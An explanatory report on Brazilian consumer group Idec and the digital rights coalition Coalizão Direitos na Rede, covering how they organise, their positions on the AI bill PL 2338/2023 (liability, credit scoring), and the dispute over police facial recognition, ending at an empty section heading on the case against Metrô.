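# Idec, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede and Brazilian civil society coalitions on AI

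## Who the partners are and how they divide the work

Idec (Instituto de Defesa de Consumidores) is a consumer association in São Paulo, Brazil, founded in 1987. Since July 2016 it has been a member of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, roughly "Rights on the Network Coalition"), an alliance of research centres, media activists, university laboratories and other groups that campaigns on digital rights. These organisations press Brazil's Congress, regulators and courts, both jointly and separately, on personal data, facial recognition, online platforms and artificial intelligence. The largest bill they work on is the AI bill (PL 2338/2023), a proposed general law on AI that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies.

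A position on any of these subjects may come from Idec alone, from the whole coalition, or from a few members signing together. The three are easy to confuse, partly because the same people and texts appear in several places.

### Idec

Idec's founders had worked at Procon-SP, the consumer agency of the state of São Paulo. Marilena Lazzarini, the first president of Idec's board, recalls in its *25 anos ao lado dos brasileiros* that they learned a great deal there about consumer disputes but also saw the agency's limits, and wanted an association outside government. Idec (2025) says in a job notice that it was one of the main groups behind the Consumer Defence Code, Brazil's 1990 consumer law.

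That code also gives Idec its power to sue. An association may bring a collective action on behalf of consumers, without first holding a vote of its members, if it has existed for at least a year and its purposes include consumer defence. According to its annual report, *Relatório de atividades* (2023), Idec had 425 lawsuits under way that year, only one of them new. A dedicated team has been running a settlement with six banks over savings lost in the economic plans of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The caseload also includes digital matters. In 2023 a São Paulo court raised the damages from R$100,000 to R$500,000 in Idec's case against ViaQuatro, a metro operator that had misused facial images of passengers.

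Most of Idec's income in 2023 was for specific projects, although it is commonly called member-funded. Of the R$28.97 million it took in that year, project income supplied R$22.2 million (77%), other individual donors R$2.9 million and members' fees R$1.58 million (about 5%). Idec can fairly be called independent of business and the state because it refuses money from companies, political parties and governments. Lazzarini said in an interview Idec published that this ban is in its statute. Some of Idec's money comes from foundations, including US$303,000 from the Ford Foundation for work on internet access, data protection and platform regulation from October 2022 to September 2024.

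### The coalition

The Coalizão Direitos na Rede grew out of Marco Civil Já!, a campaign for the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on rights online. Its members launched it in Porto Alegre on 13 July 2016, at the country's annual internet forum. Its founding text, the *Rights in Network Coalition's Declaration*, commits them to universal access and net neutrality, privacy and data protection, freedom of expression, and a strong Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), the body in which government, business, academia and civil society jointly oversee the Brazilian internet. The declaration does not mention AI, and members were worried at the time about data caps, blocked websites and police access to subscriber records without a warrant.

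Coalizão Direitos na Rede lists 43 member organisations in a July 2026 guide to its steering committee elections. It had 38 in May 2020, according to its *Combater desinformação assegurando liberdade de expressão e privacidade* (2020), and 53 by August 2025. Idec, a member since the beginning, still describes the coalition on its website as a network of more than 50 organisations. Between the August 2025 and July 2026 lists, fifteen organisations left and five joined. Those that left include Instituto Igarapé, Instituto Vero and Proteste, the only consumer association besides Idec. The new members include Childhood Brasil and Instituto Sumaúma. The coalition gives no reason for the departures in the guide, so it is unclear whether the fifteen resigned, closed or let their membership lapse.

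(The list under the 2016 declaration is no guide to the founders. It includes Data Privacy Brasil's research association, which did not exist until 2020, so the coalition has evidently replaced the original signatories with a recent membership list.)

The 43 organisations include several research centres in law and technology, such as InternetLab, and university laboratories at USP and the University of Brasília. They also include media organisations (Intervozes, the community radio association Amarc Brasil), children's rights groups (Instituto Alana), open knowledge projects (Wikimedia Brasil, Creative Commons Brasil) and specialists in surveillance (O Panóptico, LAVITS). Idec is now the only consumer association among them.

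### How a joint position comes about

Thematic working groups write the coalition's documents, and an executive secretariat signs and sends them. The working group on platform regulation prepared the coalition's July 2023 response to a consultation by the steering committee, drawing on notes the coalition had already issued (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2023). A working group was also involved in the February 2023 letter to the justice minister with the coalition's proposals on justice and public security (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2023). The executive secretary signed the August 2025 letter discussed below.

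Beyond that, the rules are not public. The coalition calls its way of working "horizontal and collaborative", but the pages where it describes itself include no statute, voting threshold or procedure for approving a joint note. An outsider cannot tell whether a text needs consensus, a majority, or only that nobody objects by a deadline.

The documents that the coalition and its members sign give a few clues about how they divide the work. When a Senate commission of jurists was doing preparatory work for an AI law, the director of LAPIN, a member that researches internet policy, forwarded a submission from organisations signing "as members" of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede. This wording is looser than a signature by the coalition itself and allows members to stay out. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Plataforma em defesa dos direitos digitais* (2023), an election programme for the steering committee,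 lists the coalition as its first signatory. Several members, including Intervozes and DiraCom, also sign under their own names, next to outside groups such as Reporters Without Borders. This suggests that a member's own signature still matters once the coalition has signed, though the members may only have wanted the visibility.

Members can publish alone, as Idec did in 2023 with a technical note on how the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, investigates and punishes violations. No published rule covers whether a member may publicly dissent from a joint note.

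### What each partner brings

The usual description of how the partners divide the work is roughly right but needs some corrections: Idec handles consumer law, complaints and lawsuits; Data Privacy Brasil does data protection research and drafts amendments; and InternetLab does legal research.

Idec does bring lawsuits, but the consumer complaints it receives are less useful for digital work than they sound. An undated profile, Consumers International's *Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor (IDEC)*, puts them at about 20,000 a year, with health insurance and banking prominent among the subjects. Some complaints do lead to digital cases. In 2023, after consumers complained, Idec formally challenged five companies, including the phone operators Claro and Vivo, for making facial biometrics compulsory for certain services. Idec also lobbies. It recorded 183 meetings and events with the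 executive branch that year and 90 with legislatures, so it does not depend on the coalition for access to government.

Data Privacy Brasil began in 2018 as a training school, added a research association in 2020 and merged the two in 2026. It has trained more than 6,000 professionals and has run courses for the ANPD, the regulator it also tries to influence. Its co-founder Bruno Bioni sat on the Senate's panel of jurists on AI, to which coalition members sent their submission. His seat there probably matters more than any set of amendments. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2020) also drafts amendments itself. In September 2020 it proposed changes to PL 2630/2020, the platform regulation bill known as the "fake news bill", including one that would have extended the bill to search engines.

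InternetLab calls itself a centre for research in law and technology. IRIS and IP.rec, a Recife institute, work in the same field, and IRIS helps to lead the coalition's AI group. InternetLab's work also goes beyond academic research. The Ford Foundation is giving it US$800,000 between November 2024 and October 2028 for "advancing digital rights" in Brazil and in international forums, and for strengthening the organisation.

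Intervozes and Artigo 19 both work on free expression. Intervozes works on the right to communication and the structure of the media, and received US$150,000 from the Ford Foundation in 2018. Artigo 19, the Brazilian branch of Article 19, also works to protect journalists and environmental defenders, and has US$300,000 from the Ford Foundation for February 2025 to January 2027. At least four members have relied on this American foundation. Sharing a funder does not mean they take the same instructions, but it is relevant when they present themselves as independent voices.

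Shared staff and board members link the groups even more closely than funding does. Rafael Zanatta coordinated Idec's digital rights programme, led a project at InternetLab and now runs Data Privacy Brasil. Mariana Rielli went from Artigo 19 to Data Privacy Brasil and was its co-director until July 2026. Rodolfo Avelino sits on the boards of Artigo 19, LAVITS and Coletivo Digital, and on Data Privacy Brasil's members' council. He also ran for the Internet Steering Committee on the coalition's 2023 programme. Graciela Selaimen, a programme director at the Ford Foundation from 2013 to 2021, is now on the boards of Idec and Data Privacy Brasil.

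This movement of people between organizations spreads expertise with little effort. A lawyer who has run consumer cases at Idec, for example, brings that experience to a data protection institute. But it also makes agreement among several members weaker evidence than their number suggests, since some of them share directors.

### The letter of 7 August 2025

The timing of the coalition's letters depends on how Congress passes bills. A bill has to pass both chambers. In the first, it goes to one or more committees, where a rapporteur (the legislator in charge of the bill) writes a report and often a full rewrite of the bill, called a substitute text. The committee votes on that text and, for major bills, so does the full chamber. The second chamber then repeats the process. If it amends the bill, the first chamber decides whether to accept the changes. The president then signs or vetoes the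 bill.

Whoever can reach the rapporteur and the committee early therefore has most of the influence, and late comments may be nearly useless. In June 2020 the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2020) pointed out that the Senate rapporteur of PL 2630/2020, Angelo Coronel, had released his latest version minutes before the session. The news site Congresso em Foco reported that he presented the next version on a Monday night for a vote on Tuesday.

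By August 2025 the AI bill was before a special committee of the Chamber, and the coalition wrote to the committee. The letter, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA, contribuições sobre o rol de direitos* (2025), came with two short papers, one on the rights in the bill and one on how it classifies risk. The coalition asked to meet committee members, their advisers or their chiefs of staff, and offered to have its working group in Brasília from 18 to 21 August. To show its experience, it listed its work on an earlier AI bill, on the jurists' commission and on the Senate committee, and a training course it had given to deputies and their staff.

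Janaina Spode, the executive secretary, signed the letter, which lists two contacts for the AI working group. Fernanda Rodrigues has an IRIS address. Paula Guedes is listed as a consultant with a personal address, but the underlying link goes to an address at Data Privacy Brasil. This suggests a connection with that organization, but the letter lists no employer for her. It isn't enough to conclude that Data Privacy Brasil wrote the papers, which the coalition credits to the working group as a whole. Idec is number 26 in the alphabetical list of 53 members at the end, and nothing in the letter shows what it contributed.

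### Speaking as one

For a deputy's office, one letter with two contacts is much easier to deal with than 53 separate requests. The coalition can also work on more subjects than any single member, since few Brazilian organisations have specialists in consumer law, policing, education and community radio. There is some evidence that acting together has an effect. After the Senate postponed its vote on PL 2630/2020 in June 2020, the coalition credited "intense social pressure" for improvements in the rapporteur's text. But the coalition was judging its own work, and internet companies and international organisations had also asked for more time. The episode is decent evidence that a broad front helps, but it shows little about how much the coalition contributed.

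The drawbacks are harder to document because members compromise in private. In its January 2025 proposals on platform regulation, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) describes the first group of measures as its "central, though not exclusive" path. The coalition may have chosen this wording to keep the support of members with other preferences, or it may only have seen more than one workable way to regulate platforms. There is no way to tell which without minutes or earlier drafts.

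The complaint about unclear authorship is better supported. Readers of the August 2025 papers cannot tell which organisations wrote them, which only agreed, and which never looked at them. The drop from 53 members to 43 within a year makes it more plausible that some never looked, since some of the fifteen that left may already have been inactive when the coalition listed them. For the same reason, a coalition letter shows only that Idec belonged to the network that sent it, unless Idec also signed separately or repeated the demand elsewhere. Technical notes and lawsuits in Idec's own name are direct evidence of what it wants.

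## The AI bill: what Idec, its partners and industry want

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed its first AI bill, PL 21/2020, in September 2021, under an urgency procedure that left little room for public participation. The bill consisted mostly of principles and did not provide for impact assessments. Under its general rule, anyone harmed by an AI system would have had to prove that someone had been careless to get compensation. After criticism from several sectors, the Senate set up a commission of 18 jurists in February 2022 to write a replacement. The commission delivered a draft that December, and in May 2023 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced it as the AI bill (PL 2338/2023). Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) give this history in a technical note for the coalition.

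### The coalition's texts of 2022 and 2023

In its submission to the jurists, dated 30 June 2022, the coalition argued largely against the Chamber's bill, and liability was one of its main complaints. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) argued that a fault rule could let a company escape liability by blaming its software. For example, if rival firms leave pricing to algorithms and the algorithms settle on the same high price, the directors can deny ordering it or even knowing about it. The coalition also pointed out that AI sold to the public can already count as a product under the Consumer Defence Code, so a badly drafted AI law could weaken existing protection.

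The submission proposed banning facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring. It also proposed a right to an explanation, a right to human review, and impact assessments that start at the design stage and continue while the system is in use.

The coalition's position on copyright was surprisingly close to that of AI developers. It wanted to keep a clause that allowed training on protected texts and extend it to images and other works, at least for research, development and innovation. It cited the immunologist Helder Nakaya, who had used photographs of a parasite to train an algorithm to recognise it under an ordinary microscope. Finding and paying the owner of every photograph would probably have made the project unworkable.

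The coalition was undecided about a regulator in 2022. It questioned creating a new authority for every technology, but feared that a law without an independent body would go unenforced. Its position was clearer by August 2023, when Azevedo and colleagues at LAPIN used their note to call for an independent regulator that can audit systems despite trade secrets. They accepted the ANPD as that regulator if it gets more money, staff and powers.

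The coalition had already published a letter supporting the new bill, and the note is favourable to it but proposes many changes. The bill allows high-risk systems but places them under heavier duties, and its list of such systems included tools that estimate whether a person will commit a crime. Azevedo and colleagues wanted these tools banned, arguing that classifying them as high-risk also makes them legal. For generative AI, they asked that regulators and research centres get access to training data, and that developers report on the pay and working conditions of the people who label it.

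### Idec's eleven points

The Senate gave the bill to a temporary committee, whose rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, produced a substitute text in 2024. Idec (2024) sent him its own comments on 8 May, a day before a separate joint submission on biometric identification. Idec wanted the Senate to:

1. make liability strict and joint for all AI systems;
2. list credit scoring as high-risk;
3. remove the exceptions to the ban on remote biometric identification in public;
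4. delete an exemption for systems based on open standards and formats, which companies might adopt to avoid liability;
5. ban autonomous weapons outright, even those under human supervision;
6. name the supervising authority and define its powers;
7. restore a specific right against unlawful discrimination, with a duty to correct bias;
8. guarantee transparency and explanations for every system, whatever its risk class;
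9. give the public a real part in the debate and in AI governance, beyond consultations and hearings;
10. make intellectual property protection subject to its social function;
11. widen the definition of indirect discrimination to cover individuals as well as groups.

Idec acknowledged that the new text had added useful provisions on workers, copyright, training and sustainable innovation, but judged that overall consumers had lost protection compared with the original bill. For example, the new text dropped the article on discrimination and kept only what Idec called a timid mention elsewhere.

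The eleven points are not equally developed. The tenth gets a single sentence of argument, while the first takes up about two pages.

### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Idec's first point combines strict liability, which means the victim does not have to prove fault, with joint liability, which means the victim can claim the whole sum from any company in the supply chain. The companies then divide the cost among themselves. Gomes's text kept strict liability only for the riskiest systems. For the rest, it presumed fault, so a company could avoid paying by proving it had taken proper care.

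The argument starts from the Consumer Defence Code, which already makes the whole supply chain strictly and jointly liable for defective products and services. Idec counts developers of software and algorithms as part of that chain. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people can expect, even if its maker was careful. A law that limited strict liability to high-risk AI would therefore give consumers less protection than the code does.

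Outside consumer relations, Idec relies on article 927 of the Civil Code, which imposes liability without fault when an activity by its nature puts other people's rights at risk. Idec treats the use of AI as such an activity. For public bodies, it cites the Constitution, which already makes the state strictly liable, and it called fault-based liability for them "flagrantly unconstitutional".

Idec argues that a presumption of fault isn't enough because AI systems are too opaque. A failure may come from poor data, a security flaw or something the system learned, and the developer holds most of the information needed to find out which. Victims and even judges are poorly placed to challenge a developer's account of its own precautions, and regulators would struggle to get evidence. Idec also argues that companies that can escape liability have less reason to monitor the quality of what they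 sell, which makes the whole market less safe.

The consumer law part of this is convincing because it would only stop a new law from undercutting an old one. The Civil Code part is weaker. "AI" covers film recommendations as well as medical diagnosis, and recommending films does not seem dangerous by nature. Opacity is a good reason to make the company prove it was not at fault, but a presumption of fault already does that. The main difference is that strict liability makes the company, rather than the victim, bear the loss when an accident happens even though everyone took proper care. Idec's best argument for strict liability is its effect on the company's incentives.

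Idec wants strict liability for all AI, but the coalition's 2023 note did not go that far. Azevedo and colleagues opposed any general rule of fault, even presumed fault, but thought the right regime depends on the case. They doubted that Brazil needed new liability rules, since the Civil Code already covers risky activities. They also objected to a clause that limited each company's liability to its own part in the damage, because victims would first have to work out who did what in a complicated supply chain. Joint liability would solve that problem.

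### Credit scoring

The original bill's list of high-risk systems included those that assess a person's ability to take on debt or set their credit rating. Gomes's draft left them out, and Idec asked for them to be put back.

Its reasons are that lenders rely heavily on scores, that consumers cannot see how algorithms produce them, and that the algorithms tend to repeat existing discrimination. Idec had worked on the subject for years through a study, a campaign called Caixa Preta do Crédito ("Black Box of Credit") and a book. It quotes a passage from the book in which the researcher Bianca Kremer argues that using credit checks in hiring feeds "statistical discrimination", which means judging a person by the characteristics of their group.

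In the section on discrimination, Idec reports that the credit bureau Serasa Experian used the first three digits of people's postcodes in its scoring, and that the result had an 83% correlation with the distribution of non-white residents. It calls this the first public documentation of algorithmic racism in Brazil's credit system, citing a chapter by Ramon Vilarino in the same book. A scoring model can treat racial groups differently without using data on race, because a neutral-looking variable can stand in for it.

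But the figure is only a correlation across areas, and three digits of an eight-digit postcode cover a lot of people. It does not show how many points a Black applicant loses, or whether two people with the same repayment record get different scores because of where they live. Answering those questions would require access to the model, which is roughly what Idec was asking for.

Lenders can fairly reply that all credit scoring judges people partly by what similar people have done, and that without it they might lend to fewer people. That would be a strong argument against a ban, but it is much weaker against a high-risk label, which would let them keep scoring applicants under closer supervision.

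### Industry's case

The Senate committee had planned to vote on the bill before the mid-2024 recess. Congresso em Foco reported that disagreements over the rapporteur's text delayed the vote, and that businesses feared "excessive regulation" and resisted liability for content. The coalition took part in the committee's hearings that July, while the text could still change. By December, when the committee was ready to vote, the bill's opponents included the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato.

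These opponents do not all have the same interests, because Google and Meta develop AI while most manufacturers buy it. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, begins its study of the bill by saying that AI offers its members automation, data analysis, lower costs and a stronger competitive position. It then describes the lack of a specific AI law as a problem, because it creates legal uncertainty for companies and makes safe and ethical use harder. So at least part of industry sees some value in a law, and the dispute is over how strict it should be.

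Supporters of a lighter law argue that paperwork burdens harmless systems as well as dangerous ones, and that small firms can least afford it. Gomes accepted much of this. He changed provisions that raised costs for business, added a simplified regime to encourage experimentation, and aimed the governance duties at high-risk systems. Idec wanted transparency and explanations for every system. It objects to limiting these rights to high-risk systems because people would first have to argue about whether a system is high-risk.

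Industry also has a better argument on liability than its general complaint about innovation. The opacity that Idec describes affects small businesses too, since a shop that buys a chatbot cannot inspect the model any more than its customers can. Under joint liability, the shop may have to pay the full claim for a defect that the developer caused, then try to recover the money from a much larger company, perhaps abroad. But the shop chose its supplier and can negotiate a contract or buy insurance, which the customer could not do. That seems enough to justify protecting consumers first, though it places a real burden on small businesses.

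### The vote in the Senate

On 5 December 2024 the government and the opposition struck a deal, and the committee approved the bill without a recorded vote. They had disagreed over passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and to combat disinformation. To get the deal, Gomes removed some passages, Brasil de Fato reported. The full Senate passed the bill five days later. Amendments kept arriving until the day of the vote, when the Senado Federal log records numbers 243 and 244.

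Three of Idec's main requests fared differently in the text that passed:

- **Liability: partly met.** The Consumer Defence Code continues to govern harm to consumers. Other cases fall under the Civil Code and special laws, and judges can shift the burden of proof to help a victim who would struggle to prove the case. There is no general rule of strict and joint liability, so the result is closer to the coalition's 2023 note than to Idec's proposal.
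- **Credit scoring: not met.** The high-risk list has no entry for it, although the regulator can add new uses.
- **A named authority: met.** The bill makes the ANPD the coordinator of AI supervision.

None of this shows that Idec changed the text. The coalition had also asked for a strong authority, and leaving liability to existing law suited companies that feared a stricter rule.

Civil society disagreed over whether to support the result. Data Privacy Brasil backed Gomes's final text in December 2024, although revisions had weakened workers' rights. A commentary in Brasil de Fato on the 28 November version accused the government of helping to dismantle a bill that could have made Brazil a global model.

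Both reactions are reasonable. A weak law still creates a regulator and some enforceable rights, and Congress can strengthen it later. But supporters who accept each round of cuts give the other side little reason to stop cutting, and in 2024 the bill still had to pass a second chamber. Data Privacy Brasil tried to avoid this by supporting the bill while still pressing for changes. It sent its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) to the Chamber's committee that September.

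### The Chamber's hearings

The Chamber's special committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) studied all but the first, which had no outside participants. The study records who spoke, which topics dominated and which new ones emerged.

| Sector | Share of speakers |
|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% |
| Government | 27.7% |
| Civil society | 21.6% |
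| Technical and scientific | 15% |

Companies and their associations had about three speakers for every two from civil society. The gap was widest in August, when some hearings had no civil society speaker. The coalition sent the committee its papers on rights and risk classes that same month.

Data Privacy Brasil was lobbying the same committee, so it had an interest in the study's result, though a count of speakers is easy to check. The count does not measure how long people spoke or whether deputies listened. A sector's share can also hide disagreement within it, since a newspaper publisher and an AI developer may both count as private sector but want opposite things on copyright. At the hearing on 10 September, for instance, one speaker named AI-assisted fraud as perhaps the greatest worry and then turned to how news organisations will survive (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). The sector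 totals also do not show whether Idec spoke. Its May 2024 submission remains the fullest statement of its position on the bill.

### Delay in 2026, and a second bill

On 10 December 2025, exactly a year after the Senate vote, the coalition asked in an open letter to see the text that the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was preparing. Six months later he still had not finished it.

Votes expected in May and June 2026 did not happen. On 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. He cited the unfinished report, other business blocking the agenda and the need to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. Ribeiro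 was still rapporteur in late August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

In early December 2026 the bill was still waiting in the Chamber. Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). On 2 December the Chamber fast-tracked 16 other bills, including one on taxing data centre services. If deputies don't vote on the AI bill in December, it goes to the Chamber that takes office on 1 February 2027. Because it came from the Senate, it would survive the change of legislature, but the new deputies could choose another rapporteur and restart the negotiations.

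Meanwhile, on 23 June 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower bill, a substitute text by deputy David Soares that merges three bills on the rights of AI consumers (PLs 4089/2024, 5441/2025 and 6586/2025). Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with AI and explain in plain language what their algorithms are for. Someone refused credit by an automated system could ask which criteria it used, appeal, and have a person review the decision. The text would also ban algorithmic discrimination and provide for audits, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

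Much of this resembles what Idec asked for in 2024, but two provisions differ. Companies could limit their explanations to protect trade secrets, whereas Idec accepted secrecy for the code but not for the basic criteria behind a decision. Consumers could have their personal data deleted from the databases used to train or run AI systems, except for data in the credit system. This exception applies only to deletion, so people could still challenge a credit decision, but it would let credit bureaus keep using the data behind the scores that Idec has criticised for years.

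## Facial recognition and personal data: prohibition or safeguards

Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance by their bodies, usually their faces, without asking them to do anything. It differs from verification, such as unlocking a phone, which compares one face with one stored face. Police cameras perform identification, comparing each passer-by with everyone on a list, as Fundação Heinrich Böll (2024) explains in a note on the technology. The software turns a face into a set of numbers, scores its similarity to each face on the list, and alerts an operator when a score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more people who are not on the list.

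Brazilian police forces already use facial recognition widely. In *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica*, Carmo (2025) presented a national survey to the Chamber of Deputies. The survey counted 337 active public security projects using the technology, with 81 million people potentially under surveillance. Its organisers include the research centre behind O Panóptico (a coalition member) and the federal public defender's office, which is suing over facial recognition cameras in São Paulo.

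### Why small error rates matter

The defendant in that lawsuit is Metrô, the state-owned company that runs several of São Paulo's metro lines. It told the court that its software had a false positive rate of about 0.1% and a false negative rate of 0.91% in a test on passport photographs. Mendonça (2024), in a law thesis on the case, points out that even a rate below 1% produces many errors when about 4 million people use the network each day.

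If 400 of those 4 million passengers were wanted by the police, and the test rates held for each passenger, the system would find about 396 of them. It would also flag about 4,000 people who are not wanted, so only one alert in eleven would be right. The real figures could be better, because an operator can set a stricter threshold and check each alert before anyone acts, but they could be worse because metro cameras capture faces at odd angles and in poor light, and a longer list creates more chances of a false match.

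When facial recognition fails to unlock a phone, the owner loses a few seconds, but a false match by the police can lead to an armed stop or a night in a cell. If the software also makes more mistakes with Black faces, innocent Black passengers will be stopped more often than innocent white passengers, and an average error rate can hide this difference.

### The case for a ban

On 9 May 2024, six signatories sent joint comments to Eduardo Gomes, the Senate rapporteur. The signatories were the coalition, the campaign #TireMeuRostoDaSuaMira ("take my face out of your sights"), the criminal justice groups Rede de Justiça Criminal and IBCCRIM, Complexos, and a research group at the federal public defenders' school. The campaign seeks a national ban on facial recognition in public security. According to *Prefeitura suspende contratação do Sistema Smart Sampa* (Palhares and Villela, 2023), Idec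 and the coalition both belong to the campaign, so the signatories overlap.

Article 14 of Gomes's substitute text prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in public places but listed exceptions. The signatories wanted the prohibition without the exceptions. They mainly argue, in Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), that the cameras scan everyone who passes, whether or not they are on a list. Exceptions would not change that, because looking for one fugitive means checking every face in the crowd. They argue that this scanning discourages people from speaking and assembling freely, and treats them as suspects without reason.

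The signatories also pointed to studies that had found more errors with Black people, especially Black women, and to cases where police had stopped innocent people after false matches. In Bahia, officers violently stopped a mother and her son. In Sergipe, they led a football fan out of a full stadium, and the state then discontinued its system. The signatories also objected to the cost, citing O Panóptico's estimate that Bahia could have bought 1,500 ambulances with the money it spent on facial recognition.

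Idec had asked for the same change in its own name a day earlier. It wrote that the exceptions were so broad they were almost the rule, and that the draft did not make clear who would supervise the police.

Idec's proposal and the joint signatories' amended article both ban only real-time biometric identification, although the joint signatories object to its use "in real time or not". Police could therefore record a protest and run the faces through a database the next day. The joint submission would also have removed biometric identification from the criteria for high-risk systems, because the signatories saw it as a type of use rather than a criterion. They left it off their proposed list of high-risk systems too, because they considered it already covered by excessive risk, the bill's category for banned systems. Searches of recorded footage could then have escaped both the ban and an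 explicit high-risk label, although the regulator might still have classified them as high-risk under other criteria.

### The exceptions and the case for them

The Senate kept the exceptions. Under the text it passed in December 2024, the police may use real-time identification in public places for:

- criminal investigations and trials, if a judge authorises it in advance, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one;
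- finding crime victims and missing people, or responding to a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
- catching people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
- recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants and other restrictions that a court has ordered.

Any use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and a public official must review the match. These four cases closely follow the April 2024 draft that Idec and the coalition had criticised.

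The first two exceptions could be quite narrow in practice. The fourth is much broader, because there are always outstanding warrants, so a city can use it to justify running its cameras all day. This exception covers most of what São Paulo's cameras already do. The ban would therefore leave the largest existing programmes mostly in place, though it would give people grounds to challenge disproportionate uses.

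Supporters of facial recognition argue mainly from results. In February 2025, after the public defender's office suggested suspending the technology, a state legislator defended Smart Sampa, the São Paulo city government's camera network, in a text published by the state assembly (Alesp, 2025). The legislator called the technology "effective and essential" and credited Smart Sampa with the arrest of 512 fugitives wanted for serious crimes such as rape, murder and drug trafficking. The network had also helped find 30 missing people. The legislator found the public defenders' position strange, given that their job is to protect citizens' fundamental rights.

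A serious argument behind this is that victims of violent crime have rights too, and that the camera only helps the police carry out a judge's existing order to arrest a fugitive. The Prefeitura de São Paulo also says it has safeguards. It says Smart Sampa complies fully with the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, builds no database of its own, and stores personal information only as images of wanted or missing people, each linked to an identifier.

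### What the arrest figures can settle

By March 2026 Smart Sampa had more than 40,000 cameras and had led to the capture of 2,915 fugitives, according to Correio da Manhã's *Smart Sampa auxiliou em 4 mil prisões em flagrante em São Paulo* (2026). That is about 2,400 more captures than the legislator had counted thirteen months earlier, or roughly 185 a month. The newspaper also credits the network with 4,010 arrests of people caught in the act. An attentive operator watching ordinary cameras could have prompted many of those arrests, so they are weaker evidence for facial recognition.

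The state has its own programme, Muralha Paulista ("São Paulo Wall"), which had made 15,000 captures by August 2026, according to *O cerco silencioso contra a criminalidade em SP* (Nogueira, 2026). It combines data from motorways, Metrô and private surveillance, so facial recognition accounts for only part of the total. *SP abre licitação de R$ 35 mi para ampliar Muralha Paulista* (Wentz, 2026) reports that in November the state opened a R$35 million tender to expand the programme's facial recognition capacity and double its camera channels.

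These numbers make it hard to argue that the systems don't work at all, but a total of successful arrests doesn't show how accurate they are, because it leaves out the people police stopped wrongly. Prefeitura de São Paulo attributes releases after a stop to outdated warrants still in the national database, errors in personal records, or faulty facial recognition. The first two matter because even a correct match can send an innocent person to a police station if the warrant is out of date. A racial breakdown of the third category would do more to settle the dispute over bias than another test on passport photographs.

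Arrests also do not show that the cameras affect crime. Some of these fugitives would have been caught anyway, and offenders may move to streets without cameras. A good test would compare crime in similar areas before and after the cameras were installed.

### Whether an accurate system would be acceptable

Better software would answer part of the case for a ban, but Idec's comments contain two positions on how much. In its point on discrimination, Idec says that an AI system should be discontinued if nobody can correct its bias or audit it, and applies this to facial recognition in public places. A system that passed an independent audit would seem to meet that objection. But no audit could meet the objection in the campaign's open letter, to which Idec then refers the Senate. The letter says that these systems inherently violate rights and so have no place in public security.

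The argument from principle is more durable than the one about errors, since error rates can fall. Its weak point is that police officers and ordinary cameras also look at everyone, and few people want to ban either. The best reply is that an officer forgets most faces within minutes, while a network of 40,000 cameras could trace one person's movements across the city at almost no cost. That is a strong objection to permanent scanning, but it seems less decisive against a one-afternoon search of a single station for a kidnapped child, which a complete ban would also rule out.

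State politicians have shown little interest in a ban. A dossier by IDMJR, an organisation that campaigns against state violence and racism, found 183 legislative proposals on AI in five state assemblies between 2023 and 2025. Bocchini (2026) reports in *Proposições legislativas sobre IA favorecem controle e vigilância* that 48% of the proposals dealt with public security and 22% with education. Most of the security proposals concerned monitoring through cameras, drones and facial recognition.

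### Idec against ViaQuatro

Idec's first lawsuit over metro cameras was about advertising. ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4, had installed advertising screens at seven stations, with cameras that counted passengers and estimated their sex, age group and emotional reaction to the adverts. Idec sued alone in 2018, and the state public defender's office later joined as a co-plaintiff. Two coalition members helped. Instituto Alana took part on behalf of children as a friend of the court (an outside party that offers arguments), and IRIS wrote a technical opinion.

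ViaQuatro replied that it only detected faces, without identifying anyone, and kept statistics rather than images. In May 2021 a judge of TJSP, the São Paulo state court, ruled that the company had not proved this. The company had passed up the chance to have an expert inspect the equipment and relied instead on a report from a separate lawsuit that three individuals had brought and lost. The judge rejected that report because Idec had played no part in producing it.

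She added that the practice would have been illegal even without identification. Merely detecting faces seemed to involve biometric data, which the LGPD treats as sensitive, and ViaQuatro did not have passengers' consent. It had also broken the Consumer Defence Code by telling passengers nothing. To start again, the company would have to inform passengers clearly and get their consent first.

Idec had asked for at least R$100 million in collective damages. In May 2023, Idec, the public defenders and the public prosecutors won R$500,000 on appeal, which goes to a public fund. The company could still appeal then, according to Idec (2023). The money is trivial for a metro operator, so the order to stop mattered more.

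The ruling is less helpful against police cameras. The judge contrasted ViaQuatro's screens with security cameras, which she called acceptable and even necessary for a public transport company. But she was writing about filming passengers and did not consider whether a company may match their faces against a police list.

### The case against Metrô

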